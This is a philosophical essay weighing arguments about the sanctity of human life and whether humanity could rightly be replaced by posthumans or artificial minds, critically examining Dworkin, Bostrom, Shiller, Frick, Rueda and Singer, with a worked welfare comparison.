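In Genesis, God forbids bloodshed because he made human beings in his own image. Catholic theologians have worked out the implications in particular detail. In *Donum vitae* (1987), an instruction on human reproduction, the Vatican's doctrinal office taught that human life is sacred because God's creative action is at work in it from the beginning. It concluded that nobody may claim a right to destroy an innocent human being directly. Nobody has such a right even over her own life, since it is not simply hers to dispose of.

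Consent therefore matters less on this view than it does to most secular moralists. Suppose that destructive uploading kills the patient and creates a new mind with her memories. Many people would let a well-informed adult choose this, but a Catholic who accepted *Donum vitae* would have to call it suicide. The instruction also condemns non-therapeutic experiments on living embryos, which would rule out much of the research needed to alter human zygotes so that they develop different brains.

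The word "directly" allows some risk to life. According to the doctrine of double effect, an act with a bad effect can be permissible if the agent does not intend that effect or use it as a means, and has a proportionately serious reason to act. A doctor may nurse plague victims even though she will probably catch the plague. By this standard, a risky trial of a treatment for ageing is not automatically wrong. Someone who believes that human nature is God's gift may well deny that making posthumans is a serious enough reason, but that claim about posthumans doesn't follow from the sanctity of each human life.

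The ban has no authority for people who don't believe in God. They may still feel strongly that there is something sacred about a human life, and Ronald Dworkin set out to explain this feeling.

### Dworkin's sacredness

Dworkin (1993), in *Life's Dominion*, considers the Austrian philosopher Joseph Popper-Lynkeus's claim that the death of any human being other than a murderer or a suicide is far more important than all the world's artistic and scientific advances. Popper-Lynkeus told doubters to imagine that the dead person was themselves or the person they loved best. Dworkin answers that this confuses intrinsic value with personal value. A woman's life may matter more to her than anything else, but he calls it "ludicrous" to think her death a worse event than the destruction of all human art and knowledge. He does accept the more modest idea that deliberately ending a life can be bad in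 itself, as destroying a great painting is.

Dworkin argues that every life is sacred because of what has gone into making it. God or evolution produces a reasoning creature from almost nothing. Parents, teachers and a whole culture then shape her character, and she increasingly shapes it herself through her own choices. Dworkin notes that the Greeks used *zoe* for biological life and *bios* for the life that a biography records. He denies that a person is literally a work of art, and calls that idea dangerous because it suggests valuing people for their style or originality.

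Unlike Moore's kind of value, this kind gives no reason to want more of it. We treat human life as sacred, Dworkin observes, but we don't believe that the more lives there are, the better. Otherwise we would have as much reason to grieve over contraception as over a premature death, since both mean that someone lives less or not at all. He proposes that a premature death is a waste because it frustrates what nature and people have already invested in a life. This explains why most people think it worse when an adolescent dies than when an infant does, although the infant loses more years. A graph of how tragic a death seems would rise from birth to late childhood or early adolescence, stay level until at least very early middle age, and then fall towards extreme old age. Nothing is frustrated when fewer people are born, because there is "no creative investment in lives that never exist."

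If Dworkin is right, the prospect of trillions of flourishing posthumans gives us no reason of this kind to create them. By Dworkin's measure, the death of a 20-year-old volunteer in a trial would also be a much greater waste than the death of a typical old person whom life extension might save, who has already done most of what they were going to do. A transhumanist can fairly object that Dworkin takes a normal lifespan for granted, and that ninety years may look like a complete life only because nobody has lived to 300.

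The comparison with art suggests that sacredness does not rule out endangering people. Museums lend paintings abroad although the plane might crash, but no decent curator would burn a Rembrandt to make room for two better pictures. We have a strong reason not to destroy a sacred thing for gain and a weaker reason not to expose it to risk. G. A. Cohen later based a general defence of keeping existing valuable things on a similar idea. Dworkin treats neither reason as absolute, and he is willing to say that the loss of all art would be worse than a death.

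Dworkin's firmest objection to lethal experiments would rest on people's equal right to life. He separates the waste of a life from the wrong done to its owner. The death of an embittered 85-year-old may waste less than the death of a promising student, but he thinks it just as wicked to murder one as the other. An unwilling prisoner therefore has a claim against the experimenters that doesn't depend on how much anyone has invested in him.

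Everitt (1994), reviewing Dworkin's *Life's Dominion*, called the idea that fertilised eggs have an innate intrinsic value no less absurd than the idea that they have rights. He said the comparison with works of art left him more convinced than ever that the thesis was indefensible. This objection is strongest against protecting embryos, in which only nature has yet invested much. Dworkin himself thinks an early embryo's death wastes much less than a later one's. It is harder to dismiss the idea that something valuable in itself is lost when an adult dies in the middle of her plans.

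### Repairing the argument

The argument from intrinsic value owes much of its appeal to the ambiguity of the term. Almost everyone agrees that a human life has value in Dworkin's sense, or at least contains things with value in Moore's. But neither kind of value makes it always wrong to endanger a life for the sake of something else of value. Anything like a ban requires Kant's dignity, the religious prohibition on killing, or a right to life, which are all more controversial and still would not forbid every act that endangers life.

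A better premise would be that it is wrong to kill people, or to expose them to a grave risk of death without their consent, in order to produce value elsewhere. Kantians and Catholics could both accept this, though Catholics would add that killing is wrong even with consent. The claim about posthumans would then have to change too, because some ways of creating them would neither kill people nor risk their lives without consent. The revised argument rules out a massacre by machines, lethal experiments on prisoners and the reckless launch of a superintelligence, but not an adult's choice to take a dangerous drug in the hope of living to 300.

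### Each life, humanity as a whole and the human kind

The repaired argument also does not apply if humanity ends without anyone being killed, because it concerns the value of each life and no life would be cut short. Anyone who still objects to such an ending must be thinking of the value of something other than individual lives.

"Human life" could mean humanity as a whole, the long common history to which every generation adds, or it could mean the human kind, the sort of creature that humans are. Individual lives, humanity as a whole and the human kind are not always lost together. An earthquake that kills a thousand people destroys lives but barely affects humanity as a whole. If people stopped having children, humanity would end without anyone dying early. And if every family gradually enhanced its children until they were no longer human, all of them might live long lives and carry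 on our history, but the human kind would disappear.

By Moore's reasoning, it would be wrong for humanity to end because people stopped having children only if this made the world worse on balance. If human life is on the whole good and nothing replaces it, a great deal of future good is lost. If successors have at least as much of what is good, the only remaining objection is whatever the last generation suffers.

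Kant's idea of dignity gives even less reason to object. Nobody uses the last generation merely as a means if its members freely choose not to have children, and people who never exist have no dignity to violate. Kant did write in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that without human beings the whole of creation would be a wasteland with no final purpose. But in his view, creation gets its purpose from beings who can act morally. Posthumans could be such beings, so this is a reason to want moral beings to come after us, whether or not they are human.

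Religious believers have a reason to oppose human extinction that secular philosophers lack. In Genesis, God tells the first humans to be fruitful and multiply, and in Isaiah he forms the earth to be inhabited. Someone who reads these passages as a commission to humankind can hold that humanity has no right to end itself, no matter how gently it does so or how good its replacements are. This claim goes beyond the sanctity of each life. The Catholic Church honours monks and nuns who never have children, so the commission presumably falls on humanity as a whole rather than on each person.

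Dworkin says outright that fewer births frustrate nobody's life, yet he thinks the survival of the species matters a great deal. He suggests that people care about it because they regard humanity as the highest achievement of God or evolution, and because its disappearance would end all knowledge, art and culture. Successors could remove the second reason by preserving all three and adding to them, and they would weaken the first if they surpassed us. But someone who sees the human species as a masterpiece could reply that a better successor is no excuse for letting it disappear, just as a superb new cathedral is no excuse for letting an old one fall down. This is probably the best secular reason for regretting a peaceful succession, but it would be hard to turn it into a duty to have children.

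### Humanity's importance in an empty universe

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) make the much stronger claim that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" as sentient, conscious and rational beings, so their disappearance would be a loss for the universe. They use this premise to support a plan for artificial successors if extinction threatens.

The argument they rely on comes from the philosopher Guy Kahane. He starts with the idea that a thing's importance within a domain depends on how much of the intrinsic value there it supplies. A good joke may be important in a dull speech but unimportant in the history of comedy. If life on Earth has intrinsic value and nothing beyond Earth does, then life on Earth accounts for all the value in the universe. Kahane adds the common assumption that humans, given all they can do and bring about, are worth far more than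 other animals. It follows that humans together have the greatest cosmic significance. Peter Singer has made the related point that if sentient beings exist only on Earth, how well the universe has gone depends entirely on how well their lives have gone.

This doesn't show that humanity's value is absolute, though much of it is plausible given the large assumption that we are alone. In the simplest case, all the values are positive and can be added. If *v* is the value of life on Earth and *u* is the value of everything elsewhere, Earth's share of the total is *v*/(*v* + *u*). When *u* is zero, that share is 100 per cent, however small *v* is. By the same reasoning, a planet inhabited only by a few contented dormice would have enormous cosmic significance. If astronomers discovered a flourishing civilisation with 99 times Earth's value, our share would fall to one per cent, but human extinction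 would destroy as much value as before.

Lavazza and Vilaça define intrinsic value as the value a thing has solely because of its own nature. Our cosmic significance depends on whether there are aliens, so it cannot be intrinsic value in that sense. Kahane's reasoning also doesn't establish that our value is positive. He notes that pessimists can accept his premise about life on Earth, since they too think it has intrinsic value, though a negative one. If they are right, humanity could be the most significant thing in the universe because it has the most negative value.

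"Absolute" could mean only that humanity's value doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, or it could mean that nothing may outweigh or replace that value. Ruling out succession requires the second meaning, but Lavazza and Vilaça can hardly intend it, because they propose transferring humanity's value to its heirs. If a suitable heir can carry on that value, it gives us no reason to prefer humans to such heirs, except for whatever is lost in the transfer.

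Some of their supporting points concern the usefulness of human life rather than its intrinsic value. They observe that everything we might value depends on life on Earth, and that only humans could deflect a large meteorite. Being necessary for other good things is instrumental value, which a machine that could deflect meteorites would also have. They also suggest that human knowledge and skills could be a gift to visiting aliens even if our successors were not conscious. That gift might benefit the aliens, but no one on Earth would have a life worth living.

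Valuing humanity collectively also does little to protect individual people. If only the collective mattered, a government could justify sacrificing ten thousand citizens to make the survival of the rest more secure. People who find this monstrous also value each individual life.

An appeal to humanity's value can become an argument for replacing humanity. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss the philosopher Richard Kraut, who thinks we should perpetuate humanity because future people would enjoy great benefits. Timothy Murphy objects that this reasoning could permit human extinction. If we could benefit our descendants more by moving them away from human nature, a concern for benefits would favour doing so. One would need to value the human kind for its own sake to avoid that conclusion.

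### Whether posthumans could have dignity too

The bioethicist Leon Kass thinks human life has intrinsic value. He writes that humans and cockroaches each have a nature specific to their species, and that we owe special respect to our own. He thinks turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might too. He predicts that if we gained full technical control over our nature, we would end up as shallow, drugged and contented as the people in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

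Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answers that nature has given us cancer, dementia and a readiness to commit murder and genocide, so a trait isn't worth keeping merely because it belongs to our nature. Bostrom also points out that Huxley's characters are not posthumans, since their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them and their mental and emotional capacities are lower than ours. Their society is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in one that let people enhance themselves.

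Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, in particular an inalienable right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence, which some people have much more of than others. He sees no reason why a posthuman could not have both. In his view, dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on its pedigree. People who live in cities, fly and telephone one another might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, but they have not lost their moral status as a result.

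The political scientist Francis Fukuyama warned that it would be dangerous to deny that humans have a unique dignity, which he traced to an essential quality he called "Factor X". Bostrom takes him to fear that the arrival of enhanced people would lower the moral status of infants, disabled people or everyone who remained unenhanced. Bostrom replies that there is no fixed supply of moral status. Western societies extended it to men without property, women and non-white peoples without having to take it from anyone else. This precedent is encouraging but limited, because none of those groups had capacities far beyond everyone else's.

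Jürgen Habermas raises a different worry about dignity, which is that people who knew someone had programmed their genes might no longer feel like free equals of that person. Bostrom answers that a person whose parents chose her genes has as much freedom as one who got them by chance, and more if the chosen genes widen her abilities. He adds that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological harm to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation.

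Bostrom is more persuasive than his critics on whether posthuman life would be degraded. Some posthuman lives would no doubt be base, as some human lives are, but there is no good reason to think all would be. He is less successful against someone who simply values humankind for its own sake. Such a person can regret the loss of humankind while admitting that posthumans may live well, just as one can regret the death of a language while admitting that the speakers' grandchildren express themselves perfectly well in another.

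Posthuman dignity also does not make it acceptable to endanger humans. The lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi fear that posthumans and ordinary humans would try to enslave or exterminate each other, and they want to make heritable genetic modification a crime against humanity. Dignity on both sides would not settle this fear, since humans have dignity and still kill one another. Bostrom needs his separate argument about laws and institutions to answer it.

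If posthumans have equal moral status, it would be wrong for humans to massacre them out of fear, but humans would keep every right they had before. Failing to create a posthuman cannot violate its dignity, because it does not yet exist, whereas the people its creation might kill already exist.

Bostrom would normally let a liberal democracy restrict people's freedom to enhance themselves or their children only when they abuse it to harm someone else. He also holds that anyone who wants to create a being capable of taking over the planet must ensure that it has humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. But his safety requirement for a superintelligence is only that launching it be less dangerous than not launching it. A programmer could meet this requirement with a machine that had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, as long as not launching it would be even more dangerous.

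## The argument for replacing humans with beings who would live better

Concern for how well future lives go might give us a duty to create posthumans, even though respect for dignity does not. If we could choose who lives on Earth two centuries from now, it seems that we should choose those who would have far better lives, even if they were not human. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) uses this idea to argue that humanity should bring about its own extinction. The argument doesn't require anyone to die for this goal, so it is a good test of whether replacing humanity could be right if nobody were killed.

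### Better lives from the same resources

Shiller assumes that we will one day be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally. They could fall in love, write novels about existential self-doubt and see the beauty of a theorem. He takes for granted that such minds could be conscious, which many philosophers dispute. He also assumes that it would be comparatively easy to spare them our vices. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy. As a result, we age, want things we can't have, act against our own interests and treat each other cruelly. An engineer designing a mind from scratch could leave out these flaws.

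Shiller's argument for human extinction depends on resources being limited. If land, energy and raw materials were unlimited, we could create artificial beings with better lives and go on having children too. But Shiller thinks that artificial beings could make much better use of resources than we do, partly because they would not need farmland. Each new human generation would then take up resources that could support better lives. He concludes that once we can design beings who live significantly better than us and use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them. In a footnote, he says that a stronger thesis is about as plausible, on which we should also replace all animal life on Earth and so end the suffering of wild animals.

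The argument resembles one about choosing children. In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed a principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. He was thinking of medical choices, such as which embryo to implant. Shiller applies the idea to the whole next generation and counts artificial minds among the possible children. He prefers his own principle, though, because he thinks our main reason to replace ourselves lies in all the generations that follow, and that a utopia that lasted forever would be worth more sacrifice than one happy generation.

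### Harming the future and failing to benefit it

Shiller's moral premise, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we ought to make future generations much better off if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. He defends it using a less controversial principle, Future Nonmaleficence, which forbids us to improve our own well-being if doing so would lower that of future generations by far more, even if this changes who they are.

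The clause about who they are is a response to the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose a government chooses coal over cleaner but more expensive energy. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so hardly anyone alive a century later would have existed under the cleaner policy. These people endure floods and heat, but their lives are worth living. The policy seems wrong even though it is hard to name anyone it made worse off. To condemn it, we apparently have to care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be.

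Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this much must also accept a duty to do more than avoid harm. He doubts the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, because he thinks it seems plausible due to the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it, and neither of his principles mentions intentions. It also doesn't help to claim that lowering well-being is wrong but not raising it is permissible, because when our choices determine who exists, no particular person's well-being goes up or down. We can only choose between a better-off population and a worse-off one, so a duty not to choose the worse one is a duty to choose the better one.

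A critic could answer that the future has a default course, which we must not make worse but need not improve. Shiller doubts that it has any such course independent of our choices. This is a fair point about energy policy, where every option changes a great deal, but it is less convincing about replacement, because people continuing to have children looks like the default if anything does.

He also points out that almost every large policy will do the far future both good and harm. If only the harms counted, we would have to reject policies that did much more good than harm. So benefits must carry some weight, but they could justify a policy without making it a duty. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer builds a theory on that distinction. He holds that the suffering in a future life can require us not to create it, whereas the happiness in it gives us only a "permitting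 reason", which helps to make creating it acceptable but never obligatory. We would be free to choose whether to create happy artificial minds that sometimes suffered. Pummer still thinks morality can require us to make the lives of future people better rather than worse, so he can condemn the coal policy.

### Extinction through fewer births

Under Shiller's proposal, replacement would be voluntary and involve no suicides, and people could still have natural children. Humanity could end within a lifetime if everybody had artificial children instead, or it could dwindle, with each generation much smaller than the last. David Benatar would call this a dying-extinction as opposed to a killing-extinction, a distinction that Torres explains. Shiller leaves open whether replacement is a duty, and allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the decision to each of us. He claims only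 that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

The limits follow from the moral premise, which applies only when the burden on existing people is comparatively small. Shiller therefore accepts that extinction would have to be possible "in relative comfort". He sees no reason why the last humans would be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial children for company.

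The argument therefore does not support a project that risks killing people. Death is not a small loss to the person who dies, so the Future Beneficence Principle does not require anyone to build a superintelligence that might kill us. Shiller also assumes that this danger is absent. He supposes that our creations could be "deeply caring, loyal, respectful", and builders who had to risk human lives to find out whether that was true would not be in the situation he describes.

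This is easy to miss in his opening pages. He mentions futurists who fear for our species once machines are smarter than we are, and says there is "something selfish about this fear". But someone who fears that a machine will kill her children is no more selfish than someone who fears a war. The remark is fairer when applied to people who would mind the end of humanity even if everyone lived to old age.

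It also matters what "comparatively" means. Shiller evidently wants the cost to be small for the people who bear it. Someone else might take the phrase to mean small in relation to the benefit, which could excuse almost anything if the future is large enough. Torres cites an estimate, popular among philosophers who give great weight to the far future, that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, or about 10⁴⁸ for every person now alive. Killing everyone would count as a low cost compared with a benefit on that scale.

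### The value of imperfection and variety

One objection is that our imperfections make our lives better, and that perfect creatures would miss the depth that comes from struggle. Shiller grants that overcoming obstacles is part of a good life and that it may require a real chance of failure. But he thinks it would be astonishing luck if we had ended up with exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach children to be bad with money so that they will value solvency more later. If some imperfection is good, designers could supply it by making creatures that die, or that look for love and mostly fail because of their own neuroses. Such obstacles might seem artificial, but to the creatures they would be as much a fact of life as our own limits are to us.

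Another objection is that medicine might perfect human beings, making it unnecessary to replace them. Shiller replies that our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair. Genes and environments interact in such complicated ways that removing one flaw might create a worse one, and he thinks it would probably be easier to start from scratch. Even perfect humans would need food and a good deal of space. This reply depends on a forecast about biology that may be wrong. Shiller also does not consider that people who are already alive could enjoy some of the benefits of enhancement.

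Humans also add to the world's diversity. Most of us want to preserve gorillas and blue whales without asking whether other animals could live better in the same place. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans, who share much the same bodies and goals. He argues that creating worse-off beings for the sake of variety may be unfair. He adds that humanity has badly damaged natural diversity and an artificial population could return much of the Earth to nature. That seems inconsistent with his footnote about replacing the wild animals. Finally, he allows that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. This is a larger concession than it looks, because humanity would then survive, though in very small numbers.

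Shiller invites readers who reject his conclusion to say which premise is false. They could deny that anyone will create artificial minds, or that we could tell if someone did. He thinks this reasonable, but it does not answer the moral question. They could hold that humans have some value that nothing else can replace. He mentions naturalness as a possibility and finds it ad hoc, though he does not discuss Dworkin's idea that we revere a thing because of what went into making it. Or they could hold that we owe little to future generations, which he calls an extreme view.

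The list leaves out a more popular position, which is that we owe a great deal to whoever will exist but don't owe anyone existence.

### A numerical comparison

Suppose that if humans continue, 10 billion future people will each have a lifetime welfare of 60 units. If artificial minds replace those future people, the same resources will support 30 billion lives at 90 units each, but the 8 billion people alive today will lose 5 units each, perhaps because they are sad to have no grandchildren. The figures are invented, and they assume that we can measure and add up welfare. The table gives the results in billions of units and counts existing people only by what they lose.

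| Outcome | Future lives | Loss to existing people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans continue | 10 × 60 = 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Replacement | 30 × 90 = 2,700 | 8 × 5 = 40 | 2,660 |
| Replacement with 80 million deaths | 2,700 | 40 + 3.2 = 43.2 | 2,656.8 |

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. The view is impersonal because it allows one outcome to be better than another even if it is better for no one who exists in both. On this view, replacement is better by 2,060 billion units of welfare.

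On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The people alive today are the only ones who exist in both outcomes, and replacement is worse for all 8 billion of them. If humans continue, nobody is worse off, because the artificial minds never exist. The person-affecting view therefore favours letting humans continue, although each person has only a little at stake.

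Better lives account for little of the gain on the total view. With only 10 billion artificial minds, future welfare would rise by 300 billion units. The remaining 1,800 billion comes from the 20 billion additional lives. On the total view, 50 billion minds at 55 units each would be even better, because they would have 2,750 billion units in total, although each would be worse off than a human. Owen Clifton makes a similar complaint in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, according to a summary by Queen's University. He argues that a dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia, so a utilitarian sum doesn't explain why losing the utopia would be so much worse.

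Now suppose that the transition kills 80 million people, roughly as many as died in the Second World War, and that each death subtracts 40 units. Together the deaths subtract 3.2 billion units, which reduces replacement's lead on the total view by about 0.16 per cent, to 2,056.8 billion. The sadness about grandchildren subtracts more, at 40 billion. If the transition killed all 8 billion people, with the same loss per death, replacement would still lead by 1,740 billion.

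Critics take results like this as an objection to adding up welfare. A person-affecting view faces the same difficulty, because the deaths raise the total losses of existing people only from 40 to 43.2 billion. To give the deaths their proper weight, we have to say either that many small losses can't add up to something worse than a death, or that people have a right not to be killed. A utilitarian can reply that intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable, and that people who kill millions to create a utopia hardly ever succeed. The second point is a good practical reason for caution, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with the deaths if the utopia were certain.

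The same arithmetic weakens the case for complete extinction. Keeping 10 million humans would take a thousandth of the resources, enough to support about 30 million artificial minds. The world would lose 2.7 billion units from those minds and gain 0.6 billion from the humans. The net loss of 2.1 billion is less than a tenth of one per cent of the total, so even a modest value in having humans around could outweigh it.

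### Whether one life can make up for another

Replaceability is the claim that creating a life can make up for the loss of another, provided that the new life is at least as good. Peter Singer discussed it in *Practical Ethics* (1979) in relation to farm animals. A meat eater may say that a chicken would never have lived if nobody ate chicken, and that another equally happy chicken will take its place. Singer thought this might justify painlessly killing animals with no sense of their own future if their lives were pleasant, which they rarely are on a modern farm. He did not extend the argument to self-aware beings. A person has plans and wants to go on living, and satisfying a new person's desires does not satisfy those of the person who died.

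Singer's distinction is a reason not to kill humans to make room for posthumans, but it doesn't apply to a child who is never conceived, since that child has no plans. Shiller's proposal treats future humans as replaceable, but not people who already exist. The total view goes much further and, as Torres observes, makes people into interchangeable containers of value. In the numerical example, it implies that creating about 36 million more artificial minds would fully make up for the deaths of 80 million people.

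### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson suggested that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. Few of us think a couple ought to have a child merely because the child would be happy, but most of us think they ought not to have one who would live in agony. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. If Narveson is right, the happiness of 20 billion additional minds is no reason to create them, and most of the gain from replacement disappears.

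Neutrality is hard to reconcile with the non-identity problem, however. If it is neutral to add someone whose welfare will be 60, and neutral to add somebody else at 90, then neither choice seems better than the other, yet nearly everyone would say that a generation with better lives is preferable. John Broome has raised a further difficulty, which Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, discusses as the greediness objection. Suppose that, over a wide range of cases, adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. The deaths of 80 million people are bad by themselves, but those deaths combined with the arrival of 30 billion happy newcomers could be neither better nor worse than no deaths and no newcomers. Neutrality was supposed to stop newcomers from outweighing deaths, but it would still let them cancel the badness of the deaths.

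Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, tries to keep the asymmetry and also solve the non-identity problem. He argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and denies that well-being is something to promote. He compares this to promising, where we have a reason to keep the promises we make but no reason to make promises in order to keep them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, describe his central principle as having "wide scope", meaning that the reason applies to the whole conditional "if you create someone, give her a good life". You can comply by giving her a good life or by creating nobody. If her life would be terrible whatever you did, you can comply only by creating nobody.

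On this theory, the happiness of 30 billion artificial minds gives us no reason to create any minds, but it might give us a reason to prefer artificial ones once we had decided to create somebody. Frick wants to explain why a woman who is going to have a child anyway should have the happier of two possible children, and if an artificial mind is one of the possible children, his explanation seems to favour it. His theory would then remove the 1,800 billion units that come from additional lives, but perhaps not the 300 billion that come from better ones. Parents can obviously reply that they want to raise a child of their own. Creating a machine in a laboratory is not another way of doing that, so choosing between a child and a machine is not really like choosing between embryos.

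The theory is controversial. Aaron (2022) argues that analogies such as promising fail, and that even if we should benefit people for their own sake, it does not follow that we have no reason to create happy people. His *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, published a year later, offers his own joint explanation of both. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes Frick's objection to treating people as interchangeable. A middle position seems possible. A mother can believe that it would be good for a second child to exist without thinking that the second could make up for losing the first.

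### Whether it matters when humanity ends

In his earlier article, Frick contrasts the wish for as many happy lives as possible with another reason to ensure humanity's survival, that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake. Someone who valued humanity in this way would not be satisfied with successors merely because they were happier. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024) presents a case against adding any such value to the welfare of future lives. If only that welfare matters, it is no objection to replacement that the future lives would not be human. If humanity has value of its own, we have to decide how much welfare to give up to keep it. In the example, keeping 10 million humans means giving up very little welfare, whereas keeping 10 billion means giving up at least 300 billion units.

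Shiller thinks that much of our resistance to extinction is mere attachment to our own kind. He cites Lenman's *On becoming extinct* (2002) against the idea that an earlier end would be inherently bad. Lenman argues that, from an impersonal standpoint, it does not matter when humanity disappears. Trisel finds this conclusion convincing in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* (2004). For Lenman, our reasons to care are personal. People want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want children to leave behind something they value. Cholbi summarises Lenman's position as holding that extinction is bad only from a "generation-centered perspective".

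Shiller cannot easily draw on Lenman for support. If the impersonal standpoint gives us no reason to want ten more generations of contented humans, it is hard to see why it would give us one to want ten generations of contented machines. Shiller could answer that he is only ranking possible successors, not claiming that there must be any. But then he needs some other reason to have successors, and Lenman's reason is that people alive now want them.

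Artificial minds might satisfy that wish for some people but not others. A composer might be happy to think that machines would love her music, but a man who longs for grandchildren would probably not feel any better. His disappointment is a harm to an existing person, so it counts under Shiller's condition. If billions of people felt it deeply, replacement would do too much harm for Shiller's argument to apply.

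Replacing humans might also wrong the dead. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong past generations. Many people gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity, and extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. This is a strong argument against leaving the planet empty, but a weaker one against replacing humans, because our successors might count as posterity. A scientist who sacrificed her health to the search for truth might be glad of artificial heirs who continued her work, but a soldier who died for his family's freedom would have had humans in mind.

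### The best interests of posthumanity

Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, considers a slower and more biological kind of replacement. Heritable genetic changes might accumulate over many generations until the enhanced population could no longer have children with everyone else, at which point biologists would recognise a new species. He formulates a Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, a duty to steer enhancement towards "a posthuman existence that is substantially more valuable than its predecessors". He explores what follows from this principle and ultimately rejects it.

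Like Shiller, Rueda starts with Savulescu's principle, but he assigns the duty to humanity as a whole. He notes that the principle applies only to people who are going to have children anyway, and he takes this condition to hold for humanity because most people want it to have descendants. If posthuman lives contained twice as much welfare as human lives, a smaller population of posthumans could have more welfare in total. Six billion posthumans with 120 units each would have 720 billion, while 10 billion humans with 60 each would have 600 billion. A strictly impartial utilitarian should then accept human extinction as a duty, not merely as an act of generosity.

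A preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy the preferences people actually have, could object that posthumans have no preferences yet. Rueda therefore appeals to an older form of utilitarianism, described by R. M. Hare, that also counts the interest possible happy people have in existing. The duty is then only as plausible as the claim that someone who may never exist has interests now, which anyone who shares Narveson's intuition will deny.

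Rueda's own first objection concerns the transition from humans to posthumans. Many people would refuse to take part, so posthumans would probably live beside humans instead of replacing them, which might lead to inequality or even violence between them. A defender might say that a mixed world could still be better than one without posthumans. Rueda replies that the goal of his principle is complete replacement, so a partial one would not satisfy it. That reply seems too quick, since a goal can be worth pursuing even if we only partly achieve it. The danger of conflict is the more serious part of the objection.

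He also thinks the principle is unjust to the generations in between. They would live through the upheaval and pay for the research with money that could have relieved poverty or slowed climate change. Laboratory animals would also suffer. The benefit might never arrive, because an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway.

The uncertainty alone would not trouble a committed utilitarian much. In the numerical example, existing people lose 40 billion units for the chance of a gain of 2,100 billion, so the attempt is worth making if the chance of success is above about two per cent and failure causes no further loss. Fairness is a better objection, because the people who lose are not the ones who benefit, however large the benefit is.

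Rueda's last objection, which he calls the alignment problem, concerns whether our idea of a good life fits a posthuman's. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that members of one species may rightly value an experience that has no value for another. A chimpanzee would be a poor judge of what makes a human life go well, and we may be equally poor judges of posthuman lives. Bostrom has replied that we already value health and intelligence, so our own values give us reason to want more of them. Rueda answers that transhumanists can't rely on this while also claiming that posthuman values would be beyond our imagination.

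The objection is stronger against planning a detailed utopia than against preventing dementia. The designers of Shiller's creatures would also choose their desires and could make them enjoy whatever lives they got. But this enjoyment would not answer the objection, because a being designed to be satisfied with very little would also be content, whether or not it was living well.

Rueda adds that posthumans might be dissatisfied with their own well-being and seek their own extinction in favour of something even better. Shiller's argument faces the same difficulty, because if the prospect of better lives is a good reason for us to be replaced, our successors will have the same reason as soon as they can design beings who would live better than they do. They could stay only if their lives were already as good as possible and no other beings could make better use of the resources.

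## Preferring humans because they are human

Many people would reject even a painless replacement by happier beings, simply because they want the future to belong to humans. Shiller suspects that this preference is a bias. Such a bias is usually called speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Defenders of the preference call it partiality, the extra weight we give to those with whom we have a special relationship, as parents do to their children. Belonging to the same species may be such a relationship, or it may justify favouritism no more than belonging to the same race does.

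### Singer's parallel with racism

Peter Singer made the charge of speciesism famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), a book about the treatment of animals on farms and in laboratories, not about posthuman successors.

1. Similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them.
2. Racists violate this principle by giving more weight to the interests of their own race.
3. Species, like race, makes no difference in itself to how much an interest matters.
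4. Therefore, giving human interests more weight merely because they are human is wrong for the same reason as racism.

If an artificial mind would enjoy its life as much as a human child would, preferring the child because it is human starts to look like preferring a white child because it is white.

One reply to the charge of discrimination is that nobody can discriminate against a being that doesn't exist. A couple who have a baby instead of building a mind have not ignored anyone's interests. This reply is incomplete, because a government that paid only white couples to have children would be racist, even though the children it failed to encourage never existed. But part of what is wrong with that policy is that it insults black people who are already alive, and there are no artificial minds to insult yet. The charge is therefore weaker against people who decline to create successors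 than it would be against people who mistreated existing ones.

### Loyalty to the species

Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, argues that people can favour humans without believing that humans matter to the universe. They need only think that humans matter more to us, which he finds unsurprising. Critics object that "it's a human being" is no more of a reason than "he's white". Williams answers that racists seldom relied on race alone when they had to justify themselves. They made false claims about the intelligence or morals of the people they excluded. But if we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help for that reason alone. He admits that this doesn't prove the preference innocent, since a critic could say it shows how deep the prejudice goes.

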